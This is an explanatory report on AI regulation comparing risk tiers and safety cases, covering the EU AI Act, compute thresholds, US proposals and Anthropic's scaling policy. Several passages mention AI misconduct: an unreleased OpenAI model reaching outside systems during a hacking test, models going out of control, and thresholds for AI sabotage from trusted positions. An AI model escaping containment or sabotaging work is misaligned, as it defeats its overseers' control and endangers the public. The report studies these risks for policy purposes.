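# Risk tiers and safety cases in AI regulation, and whether process slows AI development

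## What the two approaches are and why speed is at issue

Risk tiers and safety cases are two methods of deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to build, release or keep in use. A risk tier is a level on a fixed scale, and the same duties apply to every system at that level. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a stated setting. Governments write both methods into law, and AI companies use both to govern themselves. Most of the current debate concerns frontier models, which only a handful of companies build. These are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

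Those companies largely decide for themselves what is safe enough. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should not leave the decision to them. It says that market pressure leads developers to spend too little on safety, and that an accident could hurt people who never dealt with the developer and cause more damage than the company can pay for. It also argues that a democratic government should have a say in a technology with such large effects on society. The harms it discusses include help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and systems that escape their operators' control. In 2024 much of this was a forecast. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, with no person guiding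 each step.

The choice between risk tiers and safety cases raises three questions: which gives a more reliable judgement of whether a model is safe enough, whether a regulator can combine them, and whether the process either one requires slows a large developer so much that it falls behind its rivals.

### Sorting a model into a tier

A system moves into a higher tier when it crosses a threshold. Some thresholds use a quantity that is easy to count, most commonly training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU AI Act, for instance, has a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Other thresholds describe what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon, and tiers defined this way are called capability levels.

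Compute thresholds and capability thresholds each have a drawback. A developer can work out its training compute before training starts, so it knows whether the duties will apply. It cannot do the same with capabilities, because some of them appear unexpectedly during training. But compute is only a proxy for capability, and capability is only a proxy for risk, as Schuett and colleagues point out. Any threshold will probably cover some harmless models or miss some dangerous ones, and a cautious regulator will err toward covering harmless ones.

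Risk tiers were used in other fields before AI. Two US health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health, publish a scale of "Biosafety Levels" for laboratories that handle microbes. Each level has its own containment measures, detailed enough to specify where the handwashing sinks go. The AI company Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on this scale.

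A developer that has just trained a large chatbot might want to open it to anyone with a free online account. Under a system of tiers, the developer's own staff, an outside laboratory or a regulator measures the model. They add up the training compute, or test whether the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and use the result to put the model in a class. Each class has a list of duties, such as testing for dangerous capabilities before release, guarding the model's files against theft, and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. The developer works down the list, and an inspector can check most of it item by item. Nobody has to argue that this chatbot is safe, because the people who drew up the list have already made that judgement for every model in the class. The developer would owe none of these duties for an almost identical chatbot that fell just under the threshold.

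### Arguing that a model is safe

Safety cases come from industries where an accident can kill many people. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace them to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where safety once meant following set rules for the design of a product. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave developers no reason to examine the safety of the whole system. Safety cases instead require the developer to explain why the system is safe. The practice has since spread to defence, aerospace and self-driving cars, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adds healthcare and high-rise buildings. The definition quoted in that paper requires the system to be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment", so a safety case for a car on a paved road is not evidence that the same car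 is safe on a mountain track.

Under the safety case approach, the same chatbot counts as unsafe until its developer shows otherwise, and there is no class to put it in. The developer first has to define "safe enough", for example as a yearly chance below one in ten million that the model causes an event with a thousand or more deaths (an illustrative figure from Buhl and colleagues). It then has to argue that the chatbot meets this target, given the kind of account it is offered through and how it is monitored. The developer might argue that the model is too weak to cause serious harm however it behaves. It would submit test results as evidence and explain why those tests are enough. A reviewer looks for flaws in the reasoning, and then a board of directors or a regulator decides. If the developer later wanted to let anyone download the model and run it without monitoring, it would need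 a new argument, because the old one would not cover that use.

A safety case must explain why the evidence shows that the risk is acceptable, and a reviewer can disagree with that reasoning. Test results or a list of good practices the developer followed are not a safety case on their own, because they leave the reasoning out.

### Specific rules and outcome-based requirements

A second distinction is independent of the first. A specific rule states the action to take, so anyone can check compliance directly. An outcome-based requirement states the result to achieve and leaves the method to the developer. Schuett and colleagues, who mostly call the second kind "principle-based", explain the difference with driving. With a limit of 70 miles per hour, which is a specific rule, drivers know beforehand what they may do, and a speed camera can show whether they complied. "Drive at a reasonable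 speed" leaves drivers to work out what is reasonable in the current traffic and weather, and someone has to judge each disputed case.

For AI, a specific rule might require developers to test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release. An outcome-based requirement might be only that frontier models be safe and secure. Officials decide what good conduct is when they write a specific rule, so they need to know the answer by then. Under an outcome-based requirement, the developer decides later and with more knowledge of its own model, but is less certain that the regulator will agree.

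Most real requirements fall between these two. "Drive slowly enough to stop within the distance you can see" is more specific than "reasonable" and less specific than a limit of 70. Schuett and colleagues therefore treat the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, and they expect the right position on it to vary by requirement and shift over time.

Safety cases fit outcome-based requirements better than tiers fit specific rules. If the law requires a result and leaves the method open, the developer needs some way of showing that it got the result, and a safety case is one. Buhl and colleagues describe how regulators of nuclear power, petrochemical installations and railways already work like this. The operator submits a safety case, and the regulator must approve it before granting a licence to build or run the facility.

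The match is much looser for tiers. A tier determines which systems a duty applies to, but not how specific the duty is. The duty can be as specific as the position of a sink, or it can be open-ended, as in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, the same condition also applies during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. A model enters a tier by reaching a described capability, but someone has to argue for each model what counts as "sufficiently" minimizing the risks.

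A high tier could therefore require developers to submit a safety case. Compute thresholds can work similarly. Schuett and colleagues describe them as a first filter, where a developer above the threshold must carry out an extensive risk assessment, and the findings determine what else it has to do. Measuring a model takes less work than arguing that it is safe, so it makes some sense to measure every model and require a safety argument only for the few that might be dangerous.

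### One policy for all models, one argument for each

The phrase "safety case" is easy to confuse with "safety framework". A safety framework, such as the *Preparedness Framework*, is a company's standing policy for assessing and reducing severe risks across all its frontier models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they set out when the company will test its models and under what conditions it will halt development or deployment. Sixteen companies promised to publish such a policy ahead of an international AI summit in 2025. Some of these documents now also serve a legal purpose. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices line up with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

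A safety case covers one system. The chatbot's developer might have a framework that requires certain safeguards for any model able to help with a pathogen. In its safety case, the developer would explain why this chatbot, released in this way, is safe enough. It can draw on the framework, for instance by showing that the chatbot falls below every threshold in it. Buhl and colleagues insist that the developer must also defend the framework itself by explaining why a model below those thresholds is safe enough to release. This seems right, because a company that sets its own thresholds can always set them where its next model will pass, and a document that only confirms the pass would never reveal that.

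OpenAI has begun to add safety cases on top of risk tiers. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is rewarded for success. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, but for now OpenAI treats that as an "aspirational north star". It concedes that making safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is difficult to foresee.

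### Why speed is at issue

Both methods require people to run tests, write and review documents, answer objections and sign off. Procedural overhead is the time, staff and rework this takes. Critics complain that large organisations accumulate so many approvals that they can no longer build competitive models, and they usually cite Google's delays in releasing AI products as an example.

The claim that process slows AI development is different from the claim that regulation costs money, although people often run the two together. Buhl and colleagues count two kinds of expense for safety cases. One is managing risk to the standard that a good case presupposes, which adds little for a company that already does so. The other is keeping the records and turning them into an argument. But a rich developer can pay fifty people to write documents while training goes on, and lose no time. A review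 that costs almost nothing can also hold up a finished model for a month because the one person who can approve it is busy. Budgets are enough to test the claim about money, but testing the claim about speed requires knowing when the model was ready, when it came out, and what held it up in between. Some delays will have nothing to do with safety, such as those caused by a shortage of chips or a failed training run.

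A delay does not necessarily weaken a company's competitive position, because that depends on what its rivals have to do. If every developer must spend the same two months on review, the order in which they finish may not change. A rule can also add to a firm's duties without making the firm poorer, at least in a mathematical model described in a Fast Company Middle East commentary. In the model, each of two firms can invest in safety knowing that the other must contribute too. In some of the settings tested, such rules left both firms financially better off, with safer and better products. This result concerns profits and has no bearing on how long a review takes.

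OpenAI's new procedure may well slow AI development. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a second staff member must write a dissenting report on each safety case, the training team must reply to it, and several senior leaders then review the case, each with the power to veto the training run. 卜 expects that training may take longer and compliance may cost more. This is a reasonable guess, but no measurements support it yet.

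The events before this procedure are harder to classify. Months before OpenAI's models went out of control, two employees e-mailed executives to warn that the company was not doing enough about security. The executives ignored the warnings and told them that tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). In August, OpenAI said it was tightening security across its research systems after an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal test of its hacking ability. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

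That pause could count as a delay caused by safety procedure, since the company stopped to improve its safeguards, or by too little procedure, since earlier work on security might have made the stop unnecessary. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that OpenAI said halting training and evaluation of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage. But the company said this while urging its rivals to accept common limits, so it had a reason to stress how much a developer loses by stopping alone.

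## How laws sort AI systems into risk tiers

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the most detailed attempt so far to regulate AI with risk tiers. It covers companies anywhere in the world that sell AI systems in the EU, or whose systems produce output that people use there. It exempts military and national security uses, as well as systems that exist solely for scientific research.

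The Act mostly classifies uses of AI, so one piece of software can belong to several classes. The police may not run face-matching software live on the crowd in a public square, except in a few cases such as a search for a kidnapped child. If they run it afterwards on recorded footage, the system is high-risk. A phone maker that uses it to unlock a phone for its owner has no special duties.

The company that develops a system, which the Act calls the provider, decides which class the system belongs to. Usually no official has to agree before the system goes on sale. National authorities can later check the decision, overrule it, and fine a provider that chose a lower class to avoid the duties of a higher one.

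### From banned uses to unregulated ones

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Its lawyers would start with the list of banned practices. The 2024 Act had eight, including manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, scraping photos indiscriminately to build face-recognition databases, and reading emotions in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. Software that marked applicants down for looking nervous in a video interview would probably be illegal. For a large company, the fine can reach €35 million or 7% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

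In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which added two bans. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm White & Case, describes a ban on AI systems used to make or alter child sexual abuse material and another on "nudifier" apps, which produce intimate or sexually explicit content showing identifiable people without their consent.

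If none of the bans applies, the lawyers must check whether the software is high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they are used in an area listed in an annex to the Act: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment (including ranking job applicants), access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that already has to pass safety checks under EU law, such as a medical device or a lift, and their failure could hurt someone.

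The Omnibus narrowed this product route. According to White & Case, an AI system that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts automatically as a "safety component", as long as its failure would not endanger anyone. A program that schedules a lift to save electricity might now fall outside the high-risk class, but one that controls when the doors open would not. The Omnibus also took machinery off the list of products whose AI components must meet the full set of high-risk rules, and left the rules for machinery to further legislation.

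A system in one of the listed areas can still be exempt if it only does a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, flags departures from earlier decisions, or prepares material for someone else's assessment. The provider must write down why it thinks the exemption applies and show this to the authorities if they ask. No system that profiles people can be exempt, so the ranking software stays in the high-risk class. A tool that only converts CVs into a common format would probably be exempt.

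The provider of a high-risk system has a long list of duties:

- manage the system's risks for as long as it is in use
- check the training data for errors and bias
- keep technical documentation and automatic logs
- design the system so that a person can oversee it and stop it
- make it accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose
- report serious incidents after it goes on sale

Before the sale, the provider must also assess whether the system meets the requirements. For most of the listed areas the provider does this itself, while an outside body usually checks the AI in a medical device along with the rest of the device. The employer who buys the ranking software has duties too, such as assigning a competent person to oversee it and telling applicants it is in use.

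Transparency duties apply separately, so a high-risk system may have to meet them too. Providers must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them. Anyone who publishes a deepfake in the course of their work must disclose that it is artificial, though the rules are lighter for satire and art.

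The Act imposes almost no duties on companies for other AI systems, such as spam filters or the opponents in a video game. Companies do have to take measures to support "AI literacy" among their staff, meaning enough knowledge of the AI they work with. Before the Omnibus, they had to ensure a sufficient level of it.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, but none of the duties already in force.

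| Duties | Date in the 2024 Act | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking synthetic content |
| Two new bans | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in the listed areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
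| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay is 16 months for the listed areas and 12 months for products. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide on an independent website about the Act, warns that "the AI Act was delayed" is a misleading summary, because a company that relies on it could miss the new bans.

The main reason for the postponement was that the technical standards were not ready. Many of the high-risk duties are outcome-based. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and leaves standards bodies to define that for a given kind of system. A provider that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the law. Without the standards, the company with the ranking software would have known its class and its duties, but not how much testing was enough. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a notice on the deal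 between the European Parliament and the member states, states that the aim is to prevent legal uncertainty and have the standards and support measures in place first.

Guidance on the classification was also late. The 2024 Act required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to publish guidelines by February 2026 with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The guidelines were still a draft when the Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026).

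The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025 in a larger package that also covered privacy and cybersecurity law. Lawmakers split off the AI part and rushed it through so it would take effect before the August deadline, and it did, by six days. White & Case point out that companies get more time but not much less work. Until December 2027, though, employers can use software that meets none of the high-risk requirements to reject job applicants, which is a drawback of writing the tiers before anyone knew how to comply with them.

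### A compute threshold for general-purpose models

A large language model can rank job applicants, write poems or explain a chemical reaction, so classifying it by use does not work well. The EU therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model openly are exempt from some of these requirements.

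The Act has a higher class for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough that their failures or misuse could do damage across the whole EU. The law presumes that a model belongs there once its training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A common approximation for training compute is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it is trained on. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The results below are for three sizes of model, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which has a threshold ten times as high, is included for comparison.

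| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | EU threshold (10<sup>25</sup>) | California threshold (10<sup>26</sup>) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 billion | 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Just below | Below |
| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Above | Below |
| 1.2 trillion | 1.08 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Above | Just above |

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the class, based on factors such as its test results and how many businesses use it. The threshold therefore determines who must notify the Commission, but the Commission makes the final decision on which models belong in the class, unlike the arrangement for high-risk uses.

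A provider in this class must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. A code of practice explains how to do this in more detail. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these providers and, under the Omnibus, some of the AI systems they build on their own models.

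### Where the lines fail

Some companies cannot tell whether their AI systems count as high-risk. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 AI systems from ordinary business functions under the EU's draft AI Act. In its study, *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, it classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, but could not classify the remaining 40%. The true share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore be from 18% to 58%, while the Commission had assumed 5% to 15% when it proposed the law. Many of the unclear cases concerned critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

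The sample behind these figures was not random. Lawmakers have since added exemptions and narrowed the meaning of "safety component", so the unclear share may well be smaller now. But the exemptions also require new judgements, such as whether a tool merely prepares an assessment or in practice makes it, and a provider has an obvious interest in concluding that its tool only prepares one.

Even where the line is clear, a small change to a system can have large legal consequences. If the company with the CV converter added a score for how well each applicant fits the job, which might take a programmer an afternoon, it would have to meet all the high-risk duties. That seems defensible, because a score, unlike a tidy layout, can keep people from getting jobs. The jump at the compute threshold is harder to defend. The developer of the 110-billion-parameter model would cross it by training on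 15.2 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. That 1% more text is unlikely to make the model noticeably more dangerous, and a developer that wants to avoid the duties can stop training a little earlier.

Compute is also a poor proxy for what a model can do. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only the parameters used. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time would need about 4.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, less than half the EU threshold. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer before it replies, which adds nothing to the training compute. And a model trained on genetic sequences might be more useful to someone designing a virus than a chatbot trained with many times as much compute.

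A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that pace holds, after two years a developer can match a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP model with about 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The threshold then misses models as capable as the ones it was meant to cover. As chips get cheaper, it also covers more models that are far from the frontier. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but each change reduces the certainty that made a fixed number attractive.

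Classifying by use avoids these problems with compute, but it depends on knowing the use. An employer might set up a general chatbot to rank job applicants. Under the Act, the employer can then become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties such as checking training data it has never seen. An inspector would also have trouble finding this out, since from the outside the employer appears only to have bought a chatbot subscription.

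Supporters of compute thresholds accept most of this but reply that the alternatives are worse as a first filter. A developer can calculate a model's training compute at no cost before training starts, and an outsider can roughly check the result from the hardware. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about 29 days, and that many chips are hard to hide. Capability tests require a model that is at least partly trained, and they can miss abilities. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk Tiers*, a memo that grew out of an expert meeting at Oxford, that such tests give only a lower bound on a model's capabilities.

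This reply is convincing as long as exceeding the threshold leads only to closer scrutiny. If a harmless model exceeds the EU threshold, its developer has to go through an assessment and perhaps argue with the Commission. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is the more serious error, and the EU relies on the Commission to notice such a model and act.

### A hazard scale for the United States

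The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

On 17 November 2026 Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, proposed a federal system of risk tiers in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, announced in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Kelly objects that companies now decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. He wants a common hazard scale with specific safeguards required at each level. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would draw it up with the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The scale would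 cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

Teams of federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to the facilities and models, and would check during development whether the safeguards match the risk. Under the EU's rules for high-risk uses, by contrast, the provider classifies its own system and an official may look at it later. The plan would also require independent testing of AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, and companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil penalties.

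Kelly models the scale on the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and on the biosafety levels for laboratories. The Department of Energy categorises a facility largely by how much of each radioactive material it holds, which works because physicists can calculate what a given amount would do if it escaped. The category does not determine the safeguards, so the operator also has to write a safety analysis of the facility and get the department's approval. The nuclear system therefore already combines tiers with something close to a safety case. In biology, the right level depends on the work as well as the microbe. US guidance allowed laboratories to run routine tests on samples containing the virus that causes Covid-19 at level 2, but called for level 3 when they grew the virus.

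No quantity predicts harm from AI as well as grams of plutonium predict harm from nuclear material. Caputo and colleagues would base tiers on expected harm, which combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. In their illustration, a fairly insignificant harm might be acceptable at an 85% chance but not at 95%, and a serious harm might be acceptable at 1% but not at 5%. To estimate such figures, an assessor needs to know what the model can do, who will use it, how skilled they are and what defences they face. These estimates can change after release, so Caputo and colleagues want developers to classify each system repeatedly, from before training until after deployment.

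They think this could work for cyberattacks. Minor attacks will probably come before major ones, and organisations already report them, so there will be data to learn from. Kelly's plan to test the levels against real incidents makes sense here. It will help much less with loss of control, where Caputo and colleagues say the range of possible outcomes makes severity hard to estimate, or with an engineered pandemic, where even one incident would be unacceptable. For risks that are hard to measure, they suggest describing a set of harmful scenarios and basing the tiers on how much of a scenario has come true.

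Kelly's plan leaves open how many levels there would be, what would put a model in each one, and what safeguards each would require. A scale's success depends on these details, and the EU's experience suggests that six months is very little time to settle them. Nearly two years after the AI Act entered into force, many of the standards for its high-risk class were still unfinished.

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. Officials would then have to decide which models are too dangerous to approve, and a common risk scale is one way to keep those decisions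 consistent across companies.

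## How AI companies use capability levels

AI companies mostly use capability levels to make "if-then commitments". A company names a dangerous ability in advance, tests each new model for it, and promises specific safeguards if a model has it. For example, if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company has to hold the model back until it has built filters against dangerous questions and better protection against theft.

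With this design, a company applies strict safeguards only when a model needs them, and people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. But the design assumes that tests can show when a model needs stricter safeguards, and that the company will admit it. Anthropic, which published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, has had trouble with both assumptions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026.

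### Anthropic's first levels

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was a basic set, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for more capable models. Anthropic described both in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what stronger models would need. It committed to pause development and deployment if a model was about to become capable enough to require safeguards that were not ready.

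In its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped that its own staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model and that rivals would copy the policy. It had also hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act.

Anthropic has the best-known system of levels, but after a year it began to replace specific rules in its policy with arguments. The 2023 version required a round of tests every three months. Anthropic admitted that one round finished three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It concluded that the schedule made teams rush, and extended the interval to six months. Version 2.0, from October 2024, also stopped naming the tests in advance. Staff instead had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough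 from each threshold, and the ASL-3 requirements described the protection to achieve more than the steps to take.

In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy added thresholds for more capable models. A model would reach "CBRN-4" if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state's chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons programme. It would reach "AI R&D-4" if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and "AI R&D-5" if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

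### What the ASL-3 safeguards took

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models were unable to help a novice make a weapon, although it had not shown that they could.

The plan for these safeguards had four layers. Access controls would give vetted customers, such as safety testers, looser limits than the public. Classifiers, smaller AI models that act as filters, would check questions and answers in real time. A slower system would scan conversations afterwards with an inexpensive model and send anything suspicious to a stronger one. A response team would look for new "jailbreaks" (ways of phrasing a request that get around the safeguards) and patch them quickly.

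*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Holden Karnofsky, 2026) describes the work that Anthropic's classifiers required. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite that became version 3.0. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep them cheap and fast, and update both when either changed. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked and decide who deserved an exemption. Partner companies that offer Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. Many of the people needed for this work were busy, worked in different departments and had their own views about what was dangerous, so the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, met regularly with teams across the company.

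Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have achieved such strong protection against jailbreaks without the policy, but he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. Anthropic calls the burden on its operations "reasonable". Both are insiders' impressions, and a count of staff hours would better measure the procedural overhead. Still, they suggest that most of the work went into building and running the safeguards, and much less into deciding which level applied.

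The results for security were mixed. Staff concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, which make a large model slow to copy out. Karnofsky worries that this drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about whether ASL-3 had to stop a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing a model. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded this threat from the standard. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting around the filters, and that theft by a few employees would hardly add to it. That is plausible, but Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it had to meet it.

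### Why Anthropic dropped the levels

By version 3.0, in February 2026, Anthropic had concluded that it could not reliably tell when a model crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could not argue that the risk was low. But a model can answer questions about a pathogen without being much use to someone trying to grow one, so the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". To get better evidence, it supported a large trial in a physical laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are out before they finish. More than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

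The thresholds for AI research had the same problem. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for each stronger model, so that less would depend on deciding whether a model had reached the threshold.

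This ambiguity kept the capability level from working as an alarm. Anthropic took precautions while it was unsure, but "we cannot rule it out" is weak evidence to give a government that has other priorities.

Karnofsky's second complaint is that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive to avoid certain findings. If Anthropic had found that a model had reached CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, the policy would have required it to pause or slow down. Karnofsky expected this to damage the company severely and bring the public little benefit, and describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. But the two problems make each other worse, because an ambiguous test gives honest people more room than a clear one to talk themselves into the convenient answer.

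The safeguards at the higher levels were also out of reach. Staff generally understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to mean protecting models against theft by state-backed attackers. A report by the think tank RAND describes SL5, the top level on its scale for this kind of security, as "currently not possible". Anthropic's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of crossing the thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without a pause, potentially of years, or restrictions so tight that they would amount to one. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 to be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat the purpose.

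The last reason was competition. Anthropic argues that if it stopped development while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

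Only some of these reasons count against capability levels themselves. Competition gives a developer a reason not to pause alone, but that reason would largely disappear if a regulator applied the same levels to every developer. The regulator would also have less motive than a developer to overlook a crossed threshold. But it would face the same ambiguous biology results as Anthropic and wait just as long for laboratory studies.

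### What version 3 requires

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy separated what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Four small revisions followed between April and July. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026. The thresholds in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) are roughly as follows.

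| What AI can do | What Anthropic plans | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections of that strength to more uses and advise governments on early detection | The same kind of argument, covering well-funded teams |
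| Carry out sabotage from a trusted position, for instance inside an AI company | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Security research, full logs of AI development, tests of the models' behaviour and published findings | A strong argument covering states, company insiders and the models themselves |

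Under the right-hand column, a developer would need something close to a safety case at every threshold. Anthropic says that fixed lists of controls for future models proved "overly rigid", and that it is better to specify what a developer has to argue. It expects to meet the recommendations in the first and third rows, but does not unconditionally promise to follow the whole column.

Two kinds of document replaced the old levels. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report that covers its released models and the riskiest models it uses internally. The report assesses the overall risk and explains why the benefits justify continuing. If the decision to continue depends heavily on the claim that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Karnofsky contrasts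 risk reports with safety cases, which exist to show that a system meets a standard. A risk report only has to describe the risk, so its writers should find it easier to be honest. In practice the difference can be small. The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) consists largely of eight numbered claims with evidence for each. One of them is that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities.

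The other document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic wants to be "ambitious, yet achievable" and does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that works at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. This supports Karnofsky's view that people work harder toward a goal they can reach, although Anthropic both set the goal and decided that it had met it.

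Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The other is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic cannot yet match their protections. It concedes that it will often know too little about its rivals to tell whether either situation applies.

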